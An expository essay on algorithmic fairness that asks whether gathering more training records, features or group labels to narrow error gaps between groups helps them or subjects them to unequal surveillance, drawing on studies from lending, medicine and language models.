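# Whether collecting more data to make algorithms fairer is a neutral remedy or a form of unequal surveillance

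## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use computer systems to make predictions about people, and base decisions partly on those predictions. These systems often make more mistakes about some social groups than about others. A common remedy is to collect more data about the groups that the systems serve worse. Critics object that collecting data about people is often a way of watching them, and that the remedy applies to people whom institutions already watch more than most.

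A hypothetical lender uses a system to predict whether each applicant would repay a loan. Among applicants who would repay, the system rejects one in ten from group A and one in four from group B. People in group B have borrowed less from banks, so their credit histories are short and give the system little data. Someone at the lender suggests asking only applicants from group B for more information, such as a year of bank statements and proof that they paid their rent on time. The system should then correctly identify more of the group B applicants who would repay.

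This lender is invented, but real lenders face the same problem. In *How Costly is Noise?*, the economists Blattner and Nelson (2021) matched the credit reports of 50 million anonymised US consumers with other data and found that a widely used credit score predicts default less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. They attribute the difference mainly to what the credit files contain, and much less to how the score uses it. Lenders are also acting on the proposal, or something close to it. According to PYMNTS's *Lenders Find Creditworthy Borrowers Hiding in the Data* (2026), they now supplement conventional measures with bank transactions, cash flow and more detailed credit histories.

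### Errors and the gap between groups

The lender's system is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, here "would repay" and "would default". It learns from training records, each containing a past borrower's data and whether the borrower repaid. The facts it uses about a new applicant, such as income or length of credit history, are called features. Many classifiers combine the features into a score, and the lender approves everyone above a cutoff.

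Such a system can be wrong in two ways. If "would repay" is the positive category, a false negative is a good applicant whom the lender rejects, and a false positive is an applicant who gets the loan and then defaults. The terms are reversed when the system predicts a bad outcome. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) recounts the best-known dispute over such errors, which concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. There a false positive is a person wrongly marked as dangerous, and ProPublica reporters found that the tool made this mistake disproportionately about Black defendants.

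An error rate is the share of people affected by an error, out of those to whom it could happen. The false negative rate for group B, for example, is the share of its good applicants whom the lender rejects. The error gap is the difference between two groups' error rates. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, write it as |γ₀ − γ₁|, where γ₀ and γ₁ are the two groups' error rates. They call it the level of discrimination, though they grant that in some fields a difference in error rates may not be discriminatory.

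Here are some made-up figures for the lender. The last column gives the result for group B if the lender lowers the cutoff for that group alone.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, lower cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Wrongly rejected | 60 (10%) | 75 (25%) | 30 (10%) |
| Would default | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrongly approved | 80 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 100 (50%) |
| All mistakes | 140 (14%) | 115 (23%) | 130 (26%) |

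Six in ten applicants in each group would repay, so group B is no riskier to lend to. But the system is worse at telling which group B applicants would repay. The error gap between the groups is 15 percentage points for wrongful rejections and zero for wrongful approvals.

Is that unfair? Two much-used tests come from the computer scientists Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A lender satisfies equal opportunity if people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

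Pr(approved | would repay, group A) = Pr(approved | would repay, group B)

Equalized odds requires this and also equal approval rates for people who would default. The invented lender fails both tests, since a good applicant has a 90% chance of approval in group A and a 75% chance in group B. Lowering the cutoff for group B satisfies equal opportunity. But the lender then approves half of the bad applicants in group B, compared with a fifth of those in group A, so it still fails equalized odds, and it makes more mistakes about group B than before. Researchers call this the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. More data appeals to them because it might let the lender avoid that trade-off.

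Neither test requires equal approval rates, a rule known as demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues reject that rule partly because a lender could satisfy it by picking qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other. They compared the rules on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected trait. A single cutoff for everyone would have earned a lender 99.3% of the greatest possible profit, but Black people who would not default would have found it much harder to qualify than others. Equal opportunity would have kept 92.8% of the profit, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds costs so much because the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group that is hardest to classify.

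Hardt and colleagues count this cost as a merit of their approach. When a lender simply maximises profit, good applicants from a group it understands poorly suffer for the lender's ignorance and can do nothing about it. Under the fairness tests, the lender loses profit instead, and it can reduce that loss by investing in better classification. So the tests already give a lender a reason to gather more data, but they don't specify whom to gather it from.

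Wrongful rejections are also hard to count, because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay. Blattner and Nelson partly solved this by checking whether people who were refused a mortgage later defaulted on something else, such as a car loan. So even measuring the error gap can mean tracking other parts of people's financial lives.

### Three things called "collecting more data"

"Collecting more data" can mean gathering more training records, more features or more group labels (records of a person's race, sex, disability or other legally protected trait). Writers on both sides often don't make clear which they mean. The distinction matters because the people who provide the data don't always benefit from it.

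Suppose the lender has few files on past borrowers from group B and sets out to obtain more. The people in those files have already had their loans, so they gain from what the system learns only if they borrow again. Otherwise, the benefit goes to later applicants who resemble them. This is even starker in medicine. To predict deaths in intensive care, Chen and colleagues used the clinical notes of 25,879 adult patients from one hospital. Those patients' stays were over, so no prediction learned from their notes could change the care they had received.

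Collecting a new feature involves a different trade-off, because the applicant who sends in a year of bank statements is the person the lender is about to judge, and may get a loan because of them. But the statements can also reveal a run of overdrafts and turn an approval into a refusal, so the error rate for group B can fall while some people in group B end up worse off. A refusal might still benefit applicants who would have defaulted. The lender gains in either case because it judges applicants more accurately. Before the feature can help any applicant, though, the lender needs statements from past borrowers whose loans have ended, so that the classifier can learn what bank statements reveal about repayment.

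Group labels are mainly useful to the auditor, the person who checks the system for an error gap. Both fairness tests compare groups, so applying them requires knowing or guessing which group each person belongs to. Chen and colleagues used labels to measure the gap but kept them out of the classifiers. Hardt and colleagues also use the label in the decision itself, to set a different cutoff for each group. US credit scoring models generally may not use protected traits as inputs, so applicants who disclose their race should not expect it to help with that loan. Any benefit reaches the group later, if an auditor finds a gap and somebody closes it.

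Sometimes a label does not come from the person it describes. Blattner and Nelson, for example, identified the groups in their study using a marketing dataset from a company called Infutor.

A label also doesn't settle which group is disadvantaged. Here, the disadvantaged group is the one that a system serves worse or that society has treated worse. Several of the papers in this dispute call it the "unprivileged group". In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried six after-the-fact fairness fixes on an early warning system, using student records from a public college in Ontario. Two of the implementations took a group's size as the sign of disadvantage and ended up favouring groups that were already ahead.

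The same document can be used in more than one of these ways. A bank statement is a feature when the applicant submits it. Two years later, when the lender knows whether the borrower repaid, the statement can become part of a training record. An applicant who agreed to the first use may never have thought about the second.

### Where the dispute came from

When Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018, most technical work on fairness tried to even out errors by constraining the model or altering its training data. They thought this was a bad approach where mistakes are serious. If a hospital evens out its error rates by making predictions worse for some patients, it does not obviously help anyone. They proposed first splitting the error gap into parts with different causes, then collecting more training records or more features where a lack of either contributes to the gap. They wrote that "data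 collection is often a means to reduce discrimination without sacrificing accuracy". On this view, fairness still requires money and effort, spent on data and models. They did not treat collection as entirely harmless, and they warned of delayed effects and feedback loops. They also set aside label bias, the problem that past outcomes may be wrongly or unjustly recorded.

Other researchers focused on features, using an approach called active fairness, which means collecting more facts about the people or groups who are harder to classify until the errors even out. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020) worked out mathematically when additional features for the disadvantaged group would make its members easier to classify without changing the other group's results. The proposal made to the invented lender is nearly the same.

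Cooper, a computer scientist at Cornell, responded the same year in a short workshop paper, *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (Cooper 2020), using Dutta and colleagues as the main example. Cooper did not dispute their mathematics but objected that they seemed to treat data collection as value-neutral, as if it favoured nobody's interests. Cooper argued that collection is often a form of surveillance, that in the United States it already falls more heavily on some groups than on others, and that collecting extra features only from the disadvantaged group makes that group carry the burden of producing fair results. Cooper allowed that the answer might depend on the setting. Extra collection might be tolerable in healthcare, but for deciding who gets a mortgage, which is close to the lender's case in the opening example, it "would almost certainly not be fair".

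A year later, Cooper and Abrams (2021) repeated the objection and widened its target in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*. They also quoted the sentence from Chen and colleagues, and explained it as a recommendation to collect more features for the disadvantaged group. But Chen and colleagues had also proposed collecting more training records. An argument against demanding bank statements from group B's applicants does not necessarily apply to obtaining more old loan files, because the two practices take data from different people and benefit different people. It may still apply, but that would need a separate argument.

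The objection to data collection is one of four that Cooper and Abrams raise against research on trading fairness for accuracy. They also deny that fairness and accuracy are inherently opposed, that strict mathematical equality can stand in for fairness, and that anyone can measure fairness or accuracy apart from its historical context. Chen and colleagues likewise deny that fairness must always reduce accuracy, so the two camps are closer on this point than the tone of the exchange suggests.

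Weinberg, surveying 58 critical works on fairness in machine learning, groups similar complaints under the heading "predatory inclusion", meaning that efforts to remove bias can draw marginalised people into systems that harm them. A longer version of *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* responds to the charge of an "undue burden", without mentioning Cooper. It argues that people apply for loans and jobs willingly, and that an institution can always collect the additional features from every group.

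## How more data can narrow the gap in errors between groups

Whether more data would help group B depends on why the lender's system makes more errors for that group. Chen and colleagues separate three causes, which they call noise, variance and bias. The lender can reduce noise by collecting more features, variance by collecting more training records, and bias by using a better model, which requires no new data about anyone.

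### Noise, variance and bias

In an invented example, a lender assesses applicants with modest incomes and no missed payments on file. Those in group A have ten years of credit history, and 90% of them repay. Those in group B have one year of history, and 80% repay. Nothing else in the files separates the people who will repay from those who won't, so the lender makes the fewest errors by predicting that everyone will repay. That prediction is wrong for 10% of these applicants in group A and 20% in group B. This remaining error is noise, and no program can reduce it using the same features.

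A new feature might narrow the gap. Suppose the lender finds out who paid their rent on time. Of every 100 such applicants in group B, 78 paid on time, and 74 of those repay their loans. Of the other 22, only 6 repay. If the lender now predicts repayment for the 78 and default for the 22, it is wrong about 4 + 6 = 10 people in 100, the same rate as in group A. But the 6 applicants it now wrongly rejects would have got a loan before.

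Variance is error caused by chance in which records the program is trained on. Suppose the lender trains its program many times, each time on a different sample of past borrowers. Group A has many files, so every version predicts "would repay" for this kind of applicant. Group B has few, and one sample in ten happens to contain so many defaulters that the resulting version predicts "would default". That version is wrong for 80% of these applicants, while the others are wrong for 20%. The average error for group B is therefore 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. More training records from group B would make the unlucky version rarer and eventually reduce the error to 20%.

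| | Group A error | Group B error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few files on group B | 10% | 26% | 16 points |
| Many files on group B | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Many files, plus rent records | 10% | 10% | none |

Bias here is a statistical term, unrelated to prejudice, for error from a model that is too simple for the pattern it has to capture. Suppose the program has to reward long credit histories in the same way for everybody, and the rule that fits most borrowers puts anyone with a one-year history below the cutoff. Then it rejects all of these group B applicants and is wrong about 80% of them. With more files, the program would only produce the same wrong answer more reliably, so the lender needs a more flexible model.

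For a group *a*, Chen and colleagues write the expected error as the sum of the three parts, each averaged over the group:

error of group *a* = Nₐ + Bₐ + Vₐ

Subtracting one group from the other gives the error gap:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

For yes-or-no predictions, the noise and variance terms are weighted because an unstable prediction is sometimes right by accident. The 26% above splits into 16 points of noise and 10 of variance, rather than the 20 and 6 one might expect. Differences in noise and variance between groups can also partly cancel, as when group A has more noise and group B has more variance. Extra training records could then widen the gap while lowering everyone's error.

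Their Proposition 1 follows from the second equation. If two groups differ in noise, no model can bring the expected gap to zero without new information or more bias or variance than the best possible predictor. This is because differences in bias and variance would have to exactly offset the difference in noise, and the best possible predictor has no bias or variance. In the example, a lender that can't get its error rates below 10% for group A and 20% for group B could equalize them by deliberately misclassifying another tenth of group A. Lowering the cutoff for group B, as in the earlier table, is a milder version of the same trade.

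This is a strong argument against relying on model adjustments alone, but it supports collecting more features less than it may seem to. The proposition does not guarantee that a useful feature exists, or that it would help the group with more noise. Noise is also hard to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no estimate of it is guaranteed to converge on the true value without further assumptions about the data.

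### The experiments of 2018

They got at the causes indirectly, by training on larger and larger portions of a dataset and fitting a curve to each group's error:

error with *n* records = αn^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the number of records grows. The constant δ is the error that would remain with unlimited records, so it combines noise with any remaining model bias. If δ differs between two groups, more records of the same kind will not close the gap.

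The income experiment used 32,561 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training records cut the gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners mistaken for low earners) by 40%. But in the fitted curves, gaps of about 0.04 in false negatives and 0.08 in false positives remain even with unlimited data. With the full dataset, the false positive rates were 0.111 for men and 0.033 for women, so more records could hardly narrow that gap.

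To find out where new features might help, the researchers looked for subgroups with unusually large error gaps between men and women, and managers and executives stood out. Among them, the program missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, while in all other occupations it missed 54.3% and 46.1%. The recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, finer job categories could help, but nobody collected them to test this.

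Predictions of deaths in intensive care were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3% of the total, even though White patients made up about 71%. Black and Hispanic patients died in hospital at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%), yet the program's error rates for them were very different. So neither a group's size nor its death rate explains how accurate the program was for that group. Among cancer patients, error ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across ethnic groups. More records seemed unlikely to reduce these errors, and Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead.

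Their third dataset held 13,244 book reviews, from which a program predicted the reviewer's rating on a five-point scale. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The average squared error was 0.358 for those and 0.224 for books by men. The curves fitted to the two groups' errors flattened out at almost the same level, which suggests that noise does not explain the gap. Adding reviews of both kinds lowered both errors but left a gap between them. When the researchers fixed the number of reviews of men's books and added only reviews of women's, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. Adding features lowered the error but did not narrow the gap. This is the paper's clearest case for targeted collection of training records, though it has the lowest stakes.

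All three experiments are limited as a practical guide because the researchers only simulated data collection, by holding back part of an existing dataset and then returning it. The added records therefore came from the same place as the old ones, and the same institutions had recorded them in the same way. A lender that wants more files on group B has to get them from somewhere else, such as another bank or another decade.

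### Whose records help

The curve above treats each group as if it learned only from its own records. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, added a term for everybody's:

error of group *g* ≈ σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of records from the group and n is the number from all groups. The constants σ, τ and δ can differ between groups. If τ is large compared with σ, group B benefits from records on group A, and there is less reason to single out group B for collection. Rolf and colleagues found that the make-up of the training data generally mattered more than reweighting the records. They also noted that targeted collection can subject a group to undue surveillance or bypass its consent.

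Later work suggests that a group's own records often matter less than people assume. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deleted records of the disadvantaged group from the training data in seven datasets and measured the gap in true positive rates, which is again the equal opportunity test. Deleting four-fifths of the group's records produced no statistically significant change in any of eight group comparisons. Deleting all of them widened the gap significantly in two comparisons and narrowed it in one. One of the gaps that widened was between men and women in the same census income data that Chen and colleagues had used, where it grew from 0.08 to 0.21.

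That doesn't contradict the 40% improvement found in 2018. Chen and colleagues started with few records and added more for everyone, whereas Ceccon and colleagues removed only women's records. If high-earning men and women look much alike in the data, a program can learn most of what it needs from either group's records.

The quality of the records made more difference. When Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad ones, imitating the label bias that Chen and colleagues had set aside, the gap widened significantly in four of the eight comparisons. In the income data it again reached 0.21, so mislabelling a fifth of the successful women widened the gap as much as leaving all women out. With labels like these, dropping the group from training gave a smaller gap than keeping it in six of the eight comparisons, although most of those differences were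 small compared with the variation between runs. A lender that obtains thousands of old files in which loan officers wrongly marked group B's borrowers as bad risks could easily end up with a less fair system.

Increasing a group's share of the training data can improve accuracy for some groups and not others, and an institution may be able to predict which. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) kept the total amount of training data constant and varied one group's share from none to all of it, using chest X-rays, skin images and online comments among other data. For older patients in the X-ray data, the share made no difference. For skin images from one source, accuracy was almost 10% lower when the training data contained none of them. The groups most affected were not consistently those that were rare in the original data or those the model performed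 worst on. A better predictor was how far apart the model's internal representations of the two groups were. If the model already represents them similarly, changing the mix achieves little. Each experiment started from a model already trained on a random sample of the data, so the results apply to adjusting an existing system rather than building one from scratch.

Errors are sometimes higher for a minority group because the model was trained too briefly, not because data is lacking. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that standard training can pick up the majority's patterns first and neglect features specific to the minority. They also derived a minimum amount of extra training needed to correct this. An institution that stops training too early could wrongly blame the minority's higher errors on a lack of records.

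### Records from somewhere else

Hospitals often enlarge a dataset by adding records from other hospitals, which is much closer to what the lender would have to do. The results are erratic. According to *When More is Less* (2023), adding a second hospital's data lowered accuracy for the worst-served group in 43% of cases, even though the model was then tested on patients from the hospital that had supplied the extra data. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, attribute such results to two opposing effects. A larger dataset improves the model, but records from a different population make it fit its intended patients less well.

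In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive care records from one US hospital, then added 1,000 from another, and repeated this across twelve hospitals. For Black patients, the best choice of extra hospital raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points and the worst lowered it by 4.1. The median was a gain of 0.6. Picking the hospital with the most Black patients, or the largest share of them, did not reliably produce a good result. Adding more records from the same hospital also sometimes made predictions worse for a minority group.

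Some of these swings must be due to chance, since each test used only 400 records and in several hospitals fewer than one patient in ten was Black. But chance is unlikely to be hiding a benefit from simply adding records from the group for which the model is less accurate, because the researchers found no sign of such a benefit in any ethnic group. Accuracy tended to be better when the share of a group's patients for whom the model predicted the outcome was closer to the share who actually had it. This is partly true by arithmetic, because a model that predicts far too many or too few cases must be making many errors. To use this match as a guide, a hospital needs to know how the group's own patients fared, so it still needs some good records on them.

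### Larger models and larger datasets

Developers of large language models collect text on a huge scale, but this does not necessarily close the gaps in error between groups. For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models of different sizes and tested them on written English from several countries. With more computing power, error fell for every country, but the gap relative to US English narrowed for Canada, stayed about level for Singapore and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. When the researchers kept the model the same size and only added text, every country improved at a similar rate and the relative gaps hardly changed. The added text was general web text, so the experiment does not show what more Nigerian English would have done. The researchers leave that to future work, but they did find that countries with more English speakers online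 improved faster.

Those models were small by current standards, but the gap persists in larger ones. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) compares models' answers to the same questions in English and in other languages. It finds that larger open-weight models (which anyone can download) are more accurate, but gives no reliable evidence that the gap between English and other languages narrows as size increases. The comparison leaves out the leading commercial models, whose developers do not publish their size.

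The best recent evidence that quantity alone helps comes from image models. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) increased the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion captioned web images while keeping computing power constant. Scores on standard Western-centred tests barely improved. On photographs of household objects from around the world, one model's accuracy at naming the place of origin rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and performance improved more in rare languages than in common ones. The researchers also report smaller gaps in accuracy between groups. The gap between world regions shrank for all three sizes of model they tested, but the gap between rich and poor households changed by a point or less and grew slightly for the middle-sized model.

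Wang and colleagues got a further improvement without collecting more data. Seven rare languages together made up 0.8% of the dataset, so they repeated the data in those languages until each reached 1%. Results in the rare languages improved markedly, while results in the common ones got slightly worse.

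## Collecting more about the people who are hardest to classify

A lender can ask the applicants who are hardest to classify for more information, instead of adding training records. Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) named this approach "active fairness" and developed two versions of it in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They compare it to a hospital, where staff measure a patient's vital signs first and order further tests only while the diagnosis is uncertain. In their view, a fair health system gives all patients diagnoses of similar quality, even if some patients need more tests than others.

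### Budgets for groups and for individuals

Both versions limit the number of features the lender collects per applicant, averaged over all applicants. With group-level budgets, the lender uses the same number of features for everyone in a group but different numbers for different groups. It ranks the features by how much they help prediction, then uses perhaps the top five for group A and the top twelve for group B, adjusting the two numbers until the groups' error rates match.

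With individual-level budgets, the lender decides separately for each applicant when to stop collecting. It first sets a lower and an upper threshold for the predicted chance of repayment, say 15% and 85%. It then goes through these steps:

1. Estimate the applicant's chance of repaying from the features collected so far.
2. If the estimate is above the upper threshold, approve the loan. If it is below the lower one, refuse.
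3. If the estimate is in between, collect one more feature and go back to step 1.
4. If the features run out, or new ones have stopped making the estimate much more certain, apply the ordinary cutoff.

Two hypothetical applicants each have a 60% estimated chance of repaying a loan, based on their credit files. Proof of rent payments raises the first applicant's estimate to 75%, bank statements raise it to 88%, and the lender approves the loan. The same documents move the second applicant's estimate to 55% and then 58%. The lender stops asking for more data and refuses the loan because the estimate is below its ordinary cutoff of 65%. The second applicant has handed over as much data as the first, but the lender is still unsure whether they would repay.

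The program has to work with incomplete information, so Noriega-Campero and colleagues used a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. When a tree branches on a missing feature, the program follows both branches and averages the results. The lender can collect features in the same order for everyone, or pick for each applicant the feature it expects to change the estimate most.

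These steps do not refer to groups. People in group B may have to supply more data, but only because their estimates stay near the middle for longer. The steps do not guarantee equal error rates, so the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the ones for which the groups' error rates were equal.

Each feature counts as one unit of the budget, whether it is a date of birth or a year of bank statements. Bakker and others later dropped this simplification. The budget also covers only the people the lender is about to judge. To train the program, the researchers needed every feature for everyone in the training data.

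### Results on four public datasets

Noriega-Campero and colleagues compared their methods with randomised decisions, which Hardt and colleagues use to achieve equalized odds. If a lender's system judges group A more accurately than group B, the lender replaces some of its decisions about group A with random ones until both groups face the same error rates. This wastes information the lender already has, and some people in group A lose loans by chance.

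| Dataset | Size | Features | What the program predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican poverty | 70,305 households | 183 | Household is below the official poverty line | Urban and rural; young and old families |
| Adult income | 49,000 people | 14 | Income above $50,000 | White and non-white |
| German credit | 1,000 applicants | 24 | Applicant is creditworthy | Below and above the mean age |
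| Heart health | 906 adults | 17 | Person has a heart condition | Below and above the mean age |

The first test was to equalize one kind of error between the two groups while keeping the scores calibrated, which means that about 70% of people with a score of 70% have the predicted outcome. Group-level budgets and randomized decisions both did this on the Mexican and Adult data. But with the same total amount of information, group-level budgets gave both groups far fewer errors of both kinds than randomized decisions did.

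Equalized odds was harder to satisfy, but both versions of active fairness did so on the Mexican, German and heart data without randomising anything. When information was limited, they mostly made fewer errors than randomised decisions. Individual-level budgets tended to do best, since they don't add features for people who are already easy to classify. In the Mexican data, rural households were harder to classify than urban ones.

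On the Adult data, neither version could reach equalized odds, which requires both groups to have the same two error rates, even with as much information as possible about one group and as little as possible about the other. Randomised decisions can always equalize these rates, because a lender can always make its decisions about one group worse. Adult was also the only one of the four datasets in which the researchers compared racial groups. The experiments therefore support active fairness more strongly for differences of age and place than for differences of race, which is central to Cooper's objection.

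The comparison also depends on the limited budget. The datasets already contained all the features, and the researchers simulated collection by hiding some. A lender that already uses every available feature for everyone can't improve its decisions about group B this way. It could even out the errors only by ignoring some of what it knows about group A, which has the same drawback as randomising. Active fairness helps group B when collection is expensive and the lender shifts spending from group A to group B.

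### Screening and lending from one budget

*Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2020) models a lender that pays for loans and checks on applicants from a single budget, so money spent on checks can't be lent. The lender decides once for each applicant whether to run a check, and it tries to maximise the total benefit to society, as a government lender might.

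The paper illustrates this with 13 applicants and a budget of $2,000. A loan costs $400 and a check costs $50. Five applicants have full credit histories, and a loan to any of them has an expected benefit of $750. The other eight have no formal history, and a loan to one of them has an average benefit of $500. There are two equally common types of applicant in this group, and a loan brings $1,000 for one type and nothing for the other. A check would show which type an applicant is.

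Without checks, the lender makes five loans to the people with credit histories, for a total benefit of 5 × $750 = $3,750. If it spends $400 checking the eight people without credit histories, it can expect to find four good applicants. Lending to those four uses the remaining $1,600 and brings 4 × $1,000 = $4,000. The total benefit rises by $250, although the lender makes one fewer loan and no longer lends to anyone with a credit history. The four who fail are no worse off, apart from having undergone the check, because the lender would otherwise have turned down all eight.

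Cai and colleagues generally advise screening people near the margin, for whom the result could change the decision. This can spare people pointless questions. An applicant with a 70% chance of repaying may fall short of the confidence threshold in active fairness, but there is no reason to ask for more information if no plausible answer would bring the estimate below the cutoff.

They also require loans to the disadvantaged group to produce a minimum benefit. They don't aim for equal error rates because earlier research had shown that equalizing errors can harm the groups it is meant to protect. They tried this on the German credit data, treating people who did not own their homes as the disadvantaged group. The lender had $150,000, a loan cost $1,000 and a check cost $100. When at least $50,000 of the benefit had to come from loans to non-owners, screening raised the total benefit from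 $102,000 to $119,000.

That result probably overstates the benefit of screening. The simulated lender initially knew nothing about a non-owner except that 60% of non-owners were creditworthy, and a check then revealed everything the dataset held on that person. A real lender usually starts with at least an application form, so it has less to gain from a check.

### When another feature helps

All these methods assume that the missing features contain useful information. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* gives an exact condition for that. It starts from a group's separability, meaning how well the available features distinguish the group's members who would repay from those who would default. Let P₁(x) be the probability of seeing features x in someone who would repay, and P₀(x) the same for someone who would default. Dutta and colleagues measure separability by a quantity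 called the Chernoff information:

C(P₀, P₁) = −min log Σₓ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u, with the minimum taken over u between 0 and 1

If good and bad applicants have the same distribution of features, the sum is 1 for every u, so C is zero and the features don't help tell them apart. As the two distributions overlap less, the sum shrinks and C grows. When both outcomes are equally common, the best possible classifier has an error rate of at most e^(−C).

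Their Theorem 3 concerns a new feature X′ that the lender adds to the features X it already has. The new feature increases the disadvantaged group's separability if and only if

I(X′; Y | X, disadvantaged group) > 0

Here Y is the outcome, and I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much more someone who already knows X would learn about Y from X′. Annual income adds nothing if the lender already has all twelve monthly figures. A feature can add nothing even when it is closely related to repayment. For example, if the people who pay their rent late were exactly those with missed card payments on file, the lender would learn nothing more about repayment from rent records.

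The theorem also implies that a new feature can never reduce separability for a lender that knows the true distributions, as it would with unlimited training records. But a real lender with few files on group B might misjudge what the new feature means and make worse predictions than before. The theorem also assumes the recorded outcomes are correct, and it doesn't show how much a useful feature would help.

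The paper includes a worked example about exam scores. In the disadvantaged group, unqualified people score 1 on average and qualified people score 4. In the other group, the averages are 0 and 4. All four sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the averages are 3 standard deviations apart in the disadvantaged group and 4 in the other. For bell curves of equal width, the Chernoff information is the squared distance between the averages, in standard deviations, divided by 8. That gives 9/8 for the disadvantaged group and 16/8 = 2 for the other.

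Dutta and colleagues then add one feature for the disadvantaged group, such as a second exam. Its averages are 1 standard deviation apart, and it varies independently of the first. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance becomes 3² + 1² = 10, so separability rises from 9/8 to 10/8.

The error rates and further features below are not in the paper but extend its example. If half the people in each group are qualified, the best cutoff is halfway between the two averages. The classifier then misclassifies anyone who falls on the other side of the cutoff from their own average. The cutoff is 1.5 standard deviations from each average in the disadvantaged group, for an error rate of 6.7%, and 2 in the other group, for an error rate of 2.3%.

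| Extra features | Separability, disadvantaged group | Separability, other group | Error, disadvantaged group | Error, other group | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9/8 | 16/8 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 4.4 points |
| One, disadvantaged group only | 10/8 | 16/8 | 5.7% | 2.3% | 3.4 points |
| Seven, disadvantaged group only | 16/8 | 16/8 | 2.3% | 2.3% | none |
| One, everyone | 10/8 | 17/8 | 5.7% | 2.0% | 3.7 points |
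| Seven, everyone | 16/8 | 23/8 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 1.5 points |

Each extra feature adds 1/8 to separability, so the disadvantaged group needs seven to match the other group. These features must be independent of one another and of the exam, which is hard to achieve because facts about one person's finances or schooling usually overlap. A single very informative feature would have the same effect, if the lender could find one.

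In reply to the charge of undue burden, Dutta and colleagues suggest collecting the features from everyone. If the features are equally informative for both groups, the difference in separability then stays at 7/8 however many the lender collects. The error gap in percentage points still shrinks, because both error rates approach zero. But after seven features each, the classifier is still nearly three times as likely to be wrong about a member of the disadvantaged group. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether one cares about the number of extra mistakes or the ratio of error rates.

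The second exam also lets the decision-maker follow a fairness rule with fewer errors. Suppose the decision-maker uses a cutoff of 2 for both groups, so that each has 2.3% of its qualified members wrongly rejected. In the disadvantaged group, this cutoff lets in 15.9% of unqualified people and raises the overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%. With the second exam, the decision-maker can keep wrongful rejections at 2.3% with an overall error rate of 7.3%. This is what Dutta and colleagues mean when they write that collecting data can alleviate the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

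### Thin credit files

People with little borrowing history have "thin" credit files. Blattner and Nelson measured how much less informative credit scores are for disadvantaged groups, using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7% lower for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes.

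Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 items in the credit files. The gap changed little when they trained a separate model for each group or gave the groups equal weight in training.

The contents of the files mattered more. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less reliable for people with past defaults or few types of loan. Together, such differences account for about half of the gap. The rest is mainly among people who have never defaulted, perhaps because some groups have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to predict.

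Blattner and Nelson also added a feature, payday loan records from another bureau. Many payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans, do not report to the main credit bureaus. Adding the records did not narrow the gap. Earlier research had found that people who apply for payday loans are often already behind on their ordinary debts, so the new records may largely have repeated the old ones, as in the situation Theorem 3 describes. The records may instead have helped about equally with every group.

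They then used a model of the mortgage market to estimate what would happen if credit scores were as precise for disadvantaged groups as for everyone else. Approvals of minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap in approval rates. Approvals of low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores would also expose more bad risks. These estimates assume equally precise scores and don't show what data would produce them.

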